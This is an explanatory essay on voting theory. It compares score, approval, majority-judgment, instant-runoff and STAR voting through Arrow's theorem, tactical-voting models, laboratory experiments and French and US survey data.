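Score and approval voting do well on this list, but a "no" in the table shows only that a method can fail, not how often it does or how much harm results. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that once voters behave strategically, every method violates any condition that could tell the methods apart, and that it is better to compare how well off the results leave voters instead.

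### Arrow's theorem

Independence is also central to the best-known result in voting theory. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of turning the voters' rankings into a collective ranking can meet five conditions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form, which in plain terms is:

- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
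- It always produces a collective ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the collective ones.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

The last condition is Arrow's version of independence. It compares two sets of ballots for the same candidates, while the version in the table above compares elections with and without a losing candidate. The Borda count violates Arrow's version. Suppose one voter ranks four candidates A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last, B beats A by 8 to 7. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, A beats B by 7 to 6, although no voter has changed whether they rank A above B.

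Balinski and Laraki give a shorter proof of a weaker version of Arrow's theorem, in which the method must also treat all voters and all candidates equally. Because of independence, we can consider two candidates at a time. By May's theorem, the method must then follow the majority in each pair. But majorities can form a cycle, as they do when three voters rank the candidates *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, so the method can't always produce a ranking. Arrow's own theorem is stronger because it requires only that no voter be a dictator, not that all voters be treated equally.

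Arrow's theorem doesn't cover score voting because it applies only to methods that use rankings alone. A voter who scores three candidates 10, 9 and 0 and another who scores them 10, 1 and 0 have the same ranking, so any method within Arrow's framework must treat their ballots alike. Score voting counts these ballots differently, so two sets of ballots with the same rankings can elect different candidates, which violates Arrow's version of independence.

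But we can restate the condition for scores by requiring that the order of X and Y depend only on the scores voters give those two. Adding up scores meets this version and the other four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that electing the candidate with the highest median grade does too, at least with an odd number of voters, so even grades without numerical values are enough to avoid the theorem's result.

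Late in his life, Arrow accepted that such ballots fall outside his theorem. In a 2012 interview with the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, he said that letting voters sort candidates into three or four classes "changes the nature of voting". In an excerpt in Electowiki's *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, he agreed that the theorem applies to ranking systems and said that approval voting "implies more information".

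### How spoilers can return

The restated condition guarantees independence only if voters keep the same scores when the list of candidates changes, and they may not. A voter who wants to use the whole scale will give 10 to the best candidate available and 0 to the worst, and will have to rescale the remaining scores if either withdraws.

Return to the election that B won by 898 to 510, and add a third candidate, D, whom everyone scores 0:

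| Voters | A | B | D | A, if D withdraws | B, if D withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 510 | 898 | 0 | 510 | 490 |

With D in the race, A's supporters give B an 8 because they much prefer B to D. When D withdraws, B becomes their least favorite candidate, so they rescale their scores to use the full range and give B a 0. This changes the winner to A, which makes D a spoiler even though no voter gave D any points.

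If all voters rescale like this, score voting becomes majority rule whenever there are only two candidates. No method that follows the majority with two candidates can guarantee that removing a loser never changes the winner. In the cycle above, if *a* wins, *a* would lose to *c* by two votes to one once *b* withdrew, and the same problem arises if *b* or *c* wins. Score voting can therefore either be immune to spoilers or guarantee that the majority wins a two-candidate race, but not both, and which it does depends on how voters use the scale.

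*Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) illustrates the independence of score voting with an election in which each voter gives one point to a favourite and none to anyone else. If candidate *c* drops out, *c*'s supporters give no points, so the remaining candidates stay in the same order. Under plurality voting, those supporters would switch to other candidates and could change the winner. The comparison is unfair because voters respond to *c*'s withdrawal only under plurality. If *c*'s supporters gave their point to a second choice in the score election, they could change the winner there too. The paper defends giving no points as rational for people who see no difference between the remaining candidates, but many voters would see one.

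Rescaling doesn't always create a spoiler. In the 100-voter election, if every voter rescaled their scores to the full range, C would beat L by 600 to 400 if R withdrew, and would beat R by 650 to 350 if L withdrew. With full rescaling, removing losers until two candidates remain can never make a Condorcet winner lose.

How much voters rescale their scores to fit the candidates running is an empirical question. In the 2017 French experiment, some voters did not give even their favourite the top score, which suggests that they judged candidates by a fixed standard. But they scored only one list of candidates, so the results can't show whether their scores would have changed if a candidate had withdrawn.

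### Is one voter's 6 the same as another's?

Adding up scores is also open to Arrow's objection to comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Suppose that, in the election between A and B, A's supporters are reserved people, and each point on their ballots represents five times as much feeling as a point on the ballots of B's supporters. The 51 voters' two-point preference for A would then be worth 510 points on the other group's scale, against 490 for B, so B could no longer be defended as the choice that avoids the greater loss.

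The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. Even if we knew that a voter's preference for A over B was twice as strong as her preference for B over C, the theorem would still apply unless we could also compare her preferences with other people's. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may have very different standards for awarding a grade, their grades contain no more usable information than their rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

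Smith replies that a score has no meaning beyond its effect on the count. A 6 adds six points to a candidate's total no matter who gives it, so it means the same from every voter. Voters with stronger feelings can't gain extra influence either, because no one can score one candidate more than 10 points above another.

Smith's reply is a good answer to the charge that score voting counts people unequally. A plurality vote has the same effect whether the voter is passionate or nearly indifferent, and few people object to that. But the reply doesn't show that the candidate with the highest total would do voters the most good. That claim, like the defence of B against a majority favourite, requires scores to be at least roughly comparable as measures of what people think or feel.

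Lehtinen argues that such comparisons are legitimate when evaluating voting methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* suggests that using only rankings may be easier to justify for voting than for judging a society's welfare. Sen thought it could be reasonable to judge welfare using comparable measures of how well off people are. A planner can look at incomes or health, but an election official has only the marks on the ballot.

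Voters' scores may only need to be roughly comparable. If generous and strict scorers are spread evenly among the candidates' supporters, their differences will largely cancel out in a big electorate. The differences matter more when one candidate's supporters use the scale differently from another's. Such a difference could easily decide the close case in which A's supporters give B a 1, but it would have to be very large to reverse B's lead of 388 points.

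### Worded grades and medians

*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) introduced majority judgment, in which voters grade every candidate in words instead of numbers and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. One scale they use is Outstanding, Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and To Reject. A candidate's median is the middle grade when all their grades are lined up from best to worst. If it is Good, at least half the voters think the candidate is Good or better, and at least half think Good or worse.

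In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki argue that the traditional theory of voting starts from the wrong model and that voters should evaluate candidates instead of comparing them. They object to adding up numbers partly because a total makes sense only if every step on the scale is worth the same. In diving and figure skating, they say, going from 9 to 9.5 is much harder than going from 4.5 to 5. A median depends only on the order of the grades, so the distance between Good and Fair doesn't matter. Balinski and Laraki also argue that exaggeration is less likely to move a median than a total.

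Large electorates often give several candidates the same median grade, so majority judgment needs a tie-breaking rule. For each of two tied candidates, officials calculate the percentage of grades above the shared median and the percentage below it. If the largest of these four percentages is a share above the median, the candidate with that share ranks higher, and if it is a share below, that candidate ranks lower.

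The polling firm OpinionWay tested the method in April 2012, just before the French presidential election. Balinski and Laraki selected 737 of the 993 participants' ballots to match the national first-round result closely. The table gives six of the ten candidates in order of their majority judgment ranking. The last column is what score voting would have used if To Reject counted as 0 and Outstanding as 6:

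| Candidate | First-round vote | Median grade | Above median | Below median | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 28.7% | Good | 45.1% | 43.3% | 3.00 |
| Bayrou | 9.1% | Good | 34.1% | 40.7% | 2.79 |
| Sarkozy | 27.3% | Fair | 49.3% | 39.6% | 2.48 |
| Mélenchon | 11.0% | Fair | 42.5% | 40.4% | 2.25 |
| Poutou | 1.2% | Poor | 26.2% | 45.7% | 1.02 |
| Le Pen | 17.9% | Poor | 46.1% | 47.6% | 1.73 |

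Under majority judgment, Hollande ranks above Bayrou because, of the percentages of voters who graded each man above or below Good, the largest is the 45.1 percent who graded Hollande above it. Ranking by average score would give the same top four, but Marine Le Pen would be fifth instead of eighth. Majority judgment places her below Philippe Poutou, a far-left candidate with few enthusiasts, because 47.6 percent of voters graded her To Reject, compared with 45.7 percent for him. Her many high grades raise her average but don't affect this comparison.

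The averages depend on the assumption that the seven grades are equally spaced, which Balinski and Laraki dispute. But a median ignores a lot of information that voters might want counted. In the election between A and B, A wins with a median of 10 to B's 8, and A's median would be 10 whether the other 49 voters scored A at 0 or at 9. In the 100-voter election, C wins with a median of 6, R comes second with 4, and L comes last with 0, although L has a higher total than R.

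Balinski and Laraki regard A's victory as a strength. They call two candidates polarized if no voter grades both of them higher than another voter does, as with A and B. They prove that, in large electorates with enough grades to express everyone's preferences, majority judgment is the only method that agrees with majority rule on all such pairs and meets their other conditions, including monotonicity and independence. Majority judgment can still override a majority when the candidates aren't polarized, as in the three-voter example from Rolland and colleagues, where y wins with a median of 7 to x's 6.

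However, median grading fails the participation test. Suppose three voters give A grades of 0, 6 and 7, and give B grades of 5, 5 and 10. A wins by a median of 6 to 5. Two more voters who prefer A then arrive, and each gives A a 10 and B a 9. A's median rises to 7, but B's rises to 9, and B wins. If the grades were added up instead, these two voters could only have helped A against B.

Using medians still requires comparing one voter's judgement with another's. Officials put everyone's grades in order to find the middle one, which makes sense only if "Good" means roughly the same thing to different voters. Balinski and Laraki say that voters must share a "common language" of grades, and they cite wine tasting and judged sports as evidence that people can. But professional judges usually have written criteria and practice in applying them, while voters may disagree about what makes a good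 president.

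## How should a voter who wants to affect the result fill in the ballot?

A single ballot changes the winner only when the leading candidates are tied or very nearly tied, which almost never happens in a large electorate. But a voter who cares only about who wins can ignore every other case, because her marks make no difference in those cases.

Suppose she rates A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, and has to decide what score to give B. Each point she gives B makes B a little more likely to come out ahead in a close finish with either rival. That is bad for her if the rival is A and good if the rival is C. In the standard model, which Roger Myerson and Robert Weber published in 1993, the value of each point is

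- value of a point for B = *p*(AB) × (6 − 10) + *p*(BC) × (6 − 0)

where *p*(AB) is the chance that one point decides between A and B, and *p*(BC) is the chance that it decides between B and C. If both chances equal *p*, each point is worth −4*p* + 6*p* = 2*p*, so she should give B as many points as she can. If a close finish between A and B is three times as likely as one between B and C, each point is worth −12*p* + 6*p* = −6*p*, and she should give B a 0. In a large election her own ballot hardly affects these chances, so the tenth point is worth as much as the first. A middle score is never better than both extremes. It is equally good only when the two effects cancel exactly, which here means that a close finish between A and B is one and a half times as likely as one between B and C.

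The same sum shows that she should always give her favourite, A, a 10 and her least-liked candidate, C, a 0, because lowering A's score or raising C's can never help her. She only has to decide how to score B.

Núñez and Laslier (2014) prove a general version of this in *Preference Intensity Representation*. They call a ballot "extremal" if it scores at least some candidates differently and isn't a mixture of other ballots. A ballot of 10, 5, 0 is a mixture, because two of them add up to the same totals as one ballot of 10, 10, 0 and one of 10, 0, 0. If two methods that add up points have the same extremal ballots, apart from the size of the scale, tactical voters in a large election can produce the same winners under both. This applies to score voting and approval voting, and also to single-choice voting and cumulative voting, since a tactical voter in cumulative voting puts all her points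 on one candidate.

### When a middle score is better

The theorem fails in small electorates, where a voter may know how many points she needs. Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters, three candidates and a scale from 0 to 2. One voter values a win by X at 0, by Y at 6 and by Z at 1. She expects the other six ballots to give X 6 points, Z 5 points and Y either 2, 3 or 4, with equal chances. She gives X a 0 and Y a 2, and lots decide any tie:

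| Her score for Z | What happens | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X wins, or ties with Y one time in three | 1.00 |
| 1 | X and Z tie, and Y joins them one time in three | 1.11 |
| 2 | Z wins | 1.00 |

One point ties Z with X without putting Z ahead of Y. A committee member might be able to work this out, but a voter in a city election could not.

The theorem also doesn't apply to voters who want to express their opinions through their scores, as most voters in the 2007 French experiment apparently did. However, the experiment didn't decide anything, so they gave up no influence by being candid.

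### Who should get the top score?

If every close finish is equally likely, a voter does best by approving the candidates she likes more than the average of the field. If she has some idea of the candidates' chances of winning, she can do better by weighting the average by those chances. This assumes that the chance of a close finish between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning. If A has a 20 percent chance of winning, B 30 percent and C 50 percent, the voter above can expect a result worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.8. B is worth 6 to her, so she approves B. If the chances are 60, 30 and 10 percent, she can expect 7.8, so she does not approve B, because her approval would be more likely to stop A from winning than to stop C.

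Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, derives an even simpler rule, which he later named the leader rule. The voter needs to know only who is likely to finish first and second:

- Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected winner.
- Approve the expected winner if you prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up.
- Approve nobody else.

Laslier assumes that voters know roughly how many approvals each candidate will get, and that each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. A candidate expected to finish fourth then has almost no chance of tying for first, but any such tie would most likely be with the expected winner. As the electorate grows, the chance of the fourth candidate tying for first with anyone else becomes negligible by comparison. The voter can therefore compare each of the other candidates with the expected winner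 and ignore other comparisons.

A ballot that follows this rule is always sincere. Without Laslier's assumptions, a voter can do better by skipping a candidate and approving a worse one. eigentaylor's *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* mentions contrived cases with four or more candidates in which a voter should approve her first and third choices but not her second. This can happen if she thinks the only possible ties are between her first and second choices or between her third and fourth.

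Laslier also proves that if a Condorcet winner has a single strongest challenger, the only stable result in his model is a win for the Condorcet winner. In the 100-voter election, for example, honest scores put C first and L second. Under the leader rule, L's 40 supporters approve only L, R's 35 supporters approve R and C, and C's 25 supporters approve only C. C wins with 60 approvals to L's 40 and R's 35, the order everyone expected.

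Suppose instead that a bad poll shows L first, R second and C last. Everyone who prefers C to L approves C, so C gets 60 approvals, R gets 52 and L gets 48. C gets at least 60 approvals and neither rival gets more than 52, whichever candidates voters expect to finish first and second. But if there is no Condorcet winner, some other candidate can beat whichever one voters expect to win, and each new poll may give voters a reason to change their ballots.

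The model is weakest in how it treats uncertainty. It assumes that votes are lost independently of one another, and such losses nearly cancel out in a large electorate, but real forecasts go wrong because pollsters misjudge whole groups of voters. When several candidates have a real chance, the weighted average is probably the safer guide.

Both rules turn score voting into approval voting, but under the leader rule, everyone with the same ranking also fills in the same ballot, however strongly they feel. The claim that score voting protects a minority with strong feelings therefore depends on voters not being tactical.

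### Exaggerating against a compromise candidate

A voter who wants to beat C may simply give C a 0 without working out which close finishes are likely. In the 100-voter election, the result depends on how many do this:

| Who gives C a 0 instead of a 6 | L | C | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 432 | 700 | 418 | C |
| L's 40 supporters | 432 | 460 | 418 | C |
| R's 35 supporters | 432 | 490 | 418 | C |
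| Both groups | 432 | 250 | 418 | L |

C still wins if either L's or R's supporters give it a 0, but loses if both groups do. C doesn't need a 6 from them to win. If they all give C a score of *x*, its total is 250 + 75*x*, which is more than L's 432 when *x* is above about 2.4.

When both groups exaggerate, L's supporters get their favourite and R's supporters get the candidate they rated 0. R's supporters made a tactical mistake, because with C and L expected to finish first and second, they should have raised C to 10 to stop L. Giving C a 0 would be right only if they expected the close finish to be between C and R. R's honest total is just 14 points below L's, so a poll could easily put R ahead of L. Exaggeration is therefore most dangerous when two opposing camps each believe that they are the main challenger.

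### Two allies and one group of voters

A similar problem arises between candidates who appeal to the same people. Suppose 30 of 100 voters prefer P and like Q almost as much, another 30 prefer Q and like P almost as much, and the other 40 approve only Z:

| | Q's supporters approve both | Q's supporters approve only Q |
|---|---|---|
| **P's supporters approve both** | P 60, Q 60, Z 40: P and Q tie | P 30, Q 60, Z 40: Q wins |
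| **P's supporters approve only P** | P 60, Q 30, Z 40: P wins | P 30, Q 30, Z 40: Z wins |

Each group does best by withholding its second approval while the other group gives one. If both withhold, they elect the candidate they like least. The political scientist Jack Nagel named this the Burr dilemma in 2007, after Aaron Burr, and compared it to the game of Chicken. He pointed out that the candidates have reasons to make it worse. Each wants second approvals from the other's supporters but also wants some loyal supporters to approve nobody else, and if one candidate asks supporters to do this, the other can be provoked into doing the same.

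In the first four US presidential elections, each member of the Electoral College cast two equal votes, and the candidate with the most became president. In 1800 the Republicans meant Thomas Jefferson to be president and Aaron Burr vice-president. Every Republican elector voted for both men, who tied with 73 votes each. The Federalists had avoided this risk by having one elector withhold a vote from their second candidate. The House of Representatives had to break the tie, and the Twelfth Amendment later separated the votes for president and vice-president.

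Smith and Smith, who favour score voting, accept that Nagel has found a real weakness in approval voting. They reply that 1800 did not produce the worst outcome, since the two allies finished ahead of their opponents. *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* adds that the limit of two votes made the method different from true approval voting. The election also involved a small number of party loyalists, who could coordinate more easily than ordinary voters can.

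Smith and Smith argue that score voting eases the dilemma because a voter can give the two allies 99 and 97. On a 0 to 10 ballot, if each group in the example gave the other's candidate a 9, P and Q would both have 570 points to Z's 400. Z would win only if both groups went below about 3.3. Voters can therefore show a mild preference between the allies without electing Z, but each group is still tempted to score the ally lower than the other group does. A group that gives the ally an 8 while the other gives a 9 elects its own favourite, and the other group can respond with a 7.

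The dilemma also depends on Z's supporters approving neither P nor Q. If they expected P and Q to finish first and second, they should also approve the one they dislike less. Then, even if P's and Q's own supporters approved only their favorite, the two allies would have at least 100 approvals between them, so at least one would have 50 or more and beat Z.

### Can a second choice defeat the first?

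Approving a second candidate can make a voter's favourite lose, as the nine-voter election between A, B and C showed. Supporters of instant-runoff voting often raise this objection. On a score ballot, giving the second candidate a lower score reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

On an instant-runoff ballot, a second choice can never hurt the first, because officials don't look at it until they have eliminated the first. Voters can therefore safely rank everyone. However, they may get a worse result by ranking their favourite first. In the 100-voter election, R wins the instant runoff, which is the worst result for L's 40 supporters. If eight of them had ranked C first, L would have had 32 first choices, C 33 and R 35. Officials would then have eliminated L, and C would have beaten R by 65 to 35.

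The problem is more familiar on single-choice ballots. L wins the plurality count with 40 votes, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer C to L. If 16 of R's supporters had switched to C, C would have won by 41 to 40. R would have won by the same margin if six of the C voters who prefer R to L had switched to R. L's opponents have to agree on one of these plans, because L may still win if some voters follow each. Under approval voting, R's supporters could mark both C and R.

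With three or more possible winners, every voting method without a dictator will sometimes reward a voter for an insincere ballot. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this separately in the 1970s, and *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2012) restates their theorem. Methods can differ in how often they reward insincere voting. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, James Green-Armytage used three kinds of simulated electorate to estimate how often a group of voters could get a better result by changing its ballots together. Instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable of the eight methods he compared, while approval and score voting were among the most vulnerable. Plurality voting was the most vulnerable to voters abandoning their favourite for a stronger candidate.

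Durand and colleagues also found instant-runoff voting much harder to manipulate than score voting. But their 38 voters were imaginary telecommunications companies choosing routes for network traffic, so the result is weak evidence about elections.

These results are a serious point in favour of instant-runoff voting, but they measure opportunities for tactics, not harm to voters. An approval voter who votes tactically can keep supporting her favourite and usually only has to approve more or fewer candidates, whereas an instant-runoff voter may have to rank someone else above her favourite. And when a compromise candidate loses an instant runoff because everyone votes honestly, the loss still harms the voters who preferred that candidate.

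### Voters in the laboratory

Tactical voting is hard to study in real elections because researchers don't know what voters want or expect. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* by paying people according to who won. They ran 23 sessions in Lille, Montreal and Paris with 734 participants, most of them students. Each participant had a position on a line from 0 to 20. The five candidates stood at 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19, and participants earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. A group voted four times under each method and saw the results of each vote before the next.

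The candidate at 10 was the Condorcet winner. The table shows how often this candidate won:

| Method | Elections | Won by the centrist |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 49% |
| Two rounds | 92 | 54% |
| Approval | 24 | 79% |
| Instant runoff | 16 | 0% |

The moderates at 6 and 14 won nearly all the other elections, and the extreme candidates never won.

Under plurality voting, people learned to vote tactically. Where the model made a clear prediction, the share of votes going to the candidate closest to the voter fell from 69 percent in the first election to 45 percent in the fourth, while the share matching the best tactical choice rose from 54 to 87 percent. Participants quickly dropped weak candidates but struggled with more complicated reasoning. In two-round elections, moderate voters sometimes did best to support the centrist over their favourite, because the centrist was more likely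 to win a second round against the candidate they feared. Only 19 percent of moderates facing such a conflict made the tactical choice.

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, a 2009 working paper by Blais, Laslier and colleagues on the same experiment, looks more closely at approval voting and instant-runoff voting. Under approval voting, the leader rule correctly predicted about 87 percent of decisions to approve or not approve a candidate. Voters approved a candidate while rejecting one they preferred in only 1.5 percent of the pairs checked. Under instant-runoff voting, voters ranked about 10 percent of pairs against their own preferences, so most people ranked honestly, probably because working out a better ranking was too hard.

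The leader rule's accuracy in predicting votes doesn't show that voters reasoned that way. Blais and colleagues suspect that any simple rule based on which candidates had a chance would have made similar predictions. A voter who honestly approved every candidate above a sensible cutoff might also have matched most of those predictions.

The contrast between approval and instant-runoff voting is also less general than it looks, because every election in the experiment had the same candidates and the same spread of voters. The centrist was the closest candidate for only about a fifth of the voters, and gained no votes when the extreme candidates were eliminated, because those votes went to the moderates. The centrist was therefore bound to lose under instant-runoff voting if everyone ranked the candidates honestly. The participants didn't find a strategy that changed this, but with a different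 spread of voters, the centrist might have won on honest rankings.

Van der Straeten and colleagues review earlier experiments with three candidates, in which a divided majority defeated a minority candidate more often under approval voting than under plurality voting. In *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer study a harder case, in which the majority doesn't know which of its two candidates is better. Under plurality voting, its members can each vote for the one they think is better, which pools their knowledge but splits their votes, or they can all vote for the same candidate without using that knowledge. In theory, approval voting leaves them better off, because some can vote for both candidates while others vote only for the one they think is better.

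### Bullet votes in St. Louis and Fargo

Critics of approval voting predict that supporters of strong candidates will cast "bullet votes", marking only one name, until the method is no different from a single-choice ballot. St. Louis's primaries for mayor provide some evidence. In March 2021, the four candidates received approvals from about 57, 46, 39 and 14 percent of voters, an average of 1.56 marks per ballot. Every voter who marked more than one name added at least one extra mark, so at most 56 percent did so and at least 44 percent cast bullet votes. In March 2025, the shares were about 68, 33, 25 and 14 percent, an average of 1.4 marks per ballot, so at least 60 percent cast bullet votes.

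Bullet votes are common, and more so than in the French experiments, where the ballots listed many more candidates and the result didn't count. But they don't show that approval voting has failed. When everyone in the 100-voter election follows the leader rule, 65 voters mark one name and 35 mark two, an average of 1.35 names per ballot. C still wins, whereas L would win on a single-choice ballot. The effect of approval voting depends on whether voters whose favourite is unlikely to win mark a second name, and the average doesn't show that. It also doesn't separate tactical bullet votes from those of people who like or know only one candidate.

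The tactics in St. Louis are also slightly different because the top two candidates go on to a second election. In *Strategic voting in multi-winner elections with approval balloting*, Laslier and Van Der Straeten extend the leader rule to elections with several winners. With two winners, voters should approve each of the expected top two if they prefer that candidate to the one expected to finish third, and approve anyone else they prefer to the candidate expected to finish second. But this rule treats reaching the top two as winning, and a voter in St. Louis may also want her favourite to face a weak opponent in the second election.

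Fargo's first approval election, in June 2020, filled two seats on the city commission. Voters had reason to mark two names because they were choosing two commissioners, so the number of marks per ballot is a poor guide to how they would vote in a single-winner election.

### Adding a runoff to the scores

STAR voting, short for "Score Then Automatic Runoff", is meant to reduce exaggeration by giving voters a reason to use the middle of the scale. Mark Frohnmayer, an advocate of voting reform in Oregon, proposed it in 2014. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals become finalists. Each ballot then counts as one vote for the finalist it scores higher, or for neither if it scores them equally.

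A voter who gives both A and B a 5 has no say in the runoff if those two are the finalists. If she gives B a 4 instead, she has a full vote for A in the runoff, and B gets only one point less from her in the first stage. The runoff also protects majorities better. In the election that B won by 898 points to 510, 51 of the 100 voters preferred A. With a runoff, both candidates would be finalists and A would win by 51 to 49.

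STAR voting doesn't stop two camps from burying a compromise candidate. If the supporters of L and R all give C a 0, L and R become the finalists and R wins by 52 to 48. L's supporters would have got their favourite under score voting, but now get the candidate they like least. C needs slightly less support than under score voting, because second place is enough. An average score of just over 2.2 out of 10 from the two camps would put C in the runoff, where C beats either rival.

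Adding a runoff loses some of the advantages of adding up scores. If B's party in the 51 to 49 election nominated a second candidate with the same scores as B, the two would take both places in the runoff and shut out A, the majority favourite. This gives parties a reason to run near-copies of a popular candidate. A voter can also have a reason to lower her favourite's score if her favourite would lose the runoff to someone she dislikes, but her second choice would have won it. STAR voting also fails the participation test, which score voting by totals passes.

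Counting is also a little harder. Polling places can still report their results separately, but they have to include how many voters scored each candidate above each rival, as well as each candidate's total. With five candidates, that makes 25 numbers instead of five. Lane County, Oregon, held the first public vote on adopting the method in November 2018, and 52.4 percent of voters rejected it.

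## Which candidates do score and approval ballots favour?

Supporters of score and approval voting often claim that these ballots help candidates whom many people find acceptable, including centrists, and hold back divisive candidates. Researchers have tested this by giving real voters several types of ballot for the same election, and by simulating elections in which they know exactly what each imaginary voter wants.

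### Ten French candidates under five rules

Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting*, took the weighted ballots from the French experiment of 2012 and compared the candidates' places under the official rule, approval voting and the three score scales:

| Candidate | Official vote | Approvals | Official place | Approval | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
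| Hollande | 28.6% | 49.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 27.2% | 40.5% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Le Pen | 17.9% | 27.4% | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Mélenchon | 11.1% | 39.1% | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayrou | 9.1% | 39.2% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joly | 2.3% | 26.7% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 1.8% | 10.7% | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Poutou | 1.2% | 13.3% | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Arthaud | 0.6% | 8.4% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
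| Cheminade | 0.3% | 3.3% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

François Hollande comes first under every rule. Marine Le Pen drops from third in the official vote to fifth on approvals, and to between fifth and eighth on scores. Nicolas Sarkozy keeps second place on approvals but loses it on all three score scales, while François Bayrou, the centrist, climbs from fifth to second or third. Eva Joly, the Green candidate, gains one place at most, but she has almost as many approvals as Le Pen, who had nearly eight times as many official votes.

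The order from second to fourth is uncertain. Before weighting, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, was second with 48 percent approval and Sarkozy was fifth with 30 percent. After weighting, Sarkozy, Bayrou and Mélenchon were within 1.4 percentage points, and Baujard and colleagues declined to rank the three on such small gaps in their first account of the experiment. Hollande's lead over Bayrou on the 0 to 2 scale was only 0.94 to 0.92, and those averages come from fewer than 200 ballots at one polling station. Le Pen's fall is better supported because it appears under all four experimental rules, but her eighth place is partly due to the −1 to 1 scale, which helped little-known candidates.

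### Inclusive and exclusive candidates

Baujard and colleagues explain these changes by distinguishing two types of candidate. "Exclusive" candidates arouse strong support or opposition. "Inclusive" candidates appeal to many voters, though not always strongly, and their supporters often like other candidates too. Among people who had officially voted for another candidate, 33 percent approved of Bayrou, 31 percent of Mélenchon and 30 percent of Hollande, but only 19 percent approved of Sarkozy and 12 percent of Le Pen.

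This explanation is partly circular. Nearly everyone approved of the candidate they had officially voted for, so a candidate's gain under approval voting is almost exactly the number of approvals from other candidates' voters. If those approvals are also what makes a candidate "inclusive", then approval voting favours inclusive candidates more or less by definition.

The score ballots are a better test because they show how strongly voters felt. About half the voters gave Sarkozy and Le Pen the lowest grades, and more gave them high grades than middling ones. Hollande, Bayrou and Mélenchon got fewer of the lowest grades and more middling ones. Those middling grades add to a candidate's total, but voters can't give them on a single-choice ballot.

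Tactical voting in the official election also explains part of the difference. In Strasbourg, where the scale from 0 to 20 let voters distinguish most finely between candidates, 8.8 percent had officially voted for someone they did not score highest, and half of those votes went to Hollande. He therefore gained from tactical votes under the official rule and from wide acceptance under the others, though few ballots were tactical.

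### The 2016 US presidential election

Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, analysed a similar comparison in the United States. The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, designed the survey, and the polling firm GfK ran it online from 3 to 8 November 2016 with a panel chosen to represent American adults. Each respondent saw one of two candidate lists, chosen at random. Of the 2,347 people with usable answers, 1,159 saw Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Gary Johnson and Jill Stein. The other 1,188 saw those four plus Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz, Michael Bloomberg, Evan McMullin and Darrell Castle.

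Everyone voted by plurality, approval, 0 to 5 scores and instant runoff, in random order, with at most three rankings on the instant-runoff ballot. The table gives percentages of respondents for the first two methods and average scores for the third:

| Candidate | Plurality, 4 | Plurality, 9 | Approval, 4 | Approval, 9 | Score, 4 | Score, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 47.7 | 31.4 | 50.1 | 39.8 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
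| Trump | 40.5 | 27.8 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Sanders | | 20.0 | | 39.3 | | 2.72 |
| Cruz | | 9.7 | | 21.5 | | 1.93 |
| Johnson | 8.3 | 4.5 | 20.7 | 12.2 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| Bloomberg | | 4.4 | | 11.7 | | 1.67 |
| McMullin | | 1.7 | | 7.6 | | 1.36 |
| Stein | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| Castle | | 0.2 | | 2.2 | | 0.95 |

With four candidates, Clinton wins under every method. With nine, she still wins under plurality and instant-runoff voting, but her half-point lead over Sanders under approval voting is well within sampling error, and she clearly loses to him under score voting. In the instant runoff, the last three candidates are Trump with 39 percent, Clinton with 33 and Sanders with 28. Sanders is eliminated, and Clinton then beats Trump by 54 to 46.

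Respondents also rated from 0 to 5 how much they honestly wanted each candidate elected, regardless of the candidate's chances. Sanders again had the highest average, with 2.35 to Clinton's 2.11. When Igersheim and colleagues applied the plurality and instant-runoff rules to these ratings, Clinton still won. The winners therefore differed mainly because of the counting rules rather than tactical voting.

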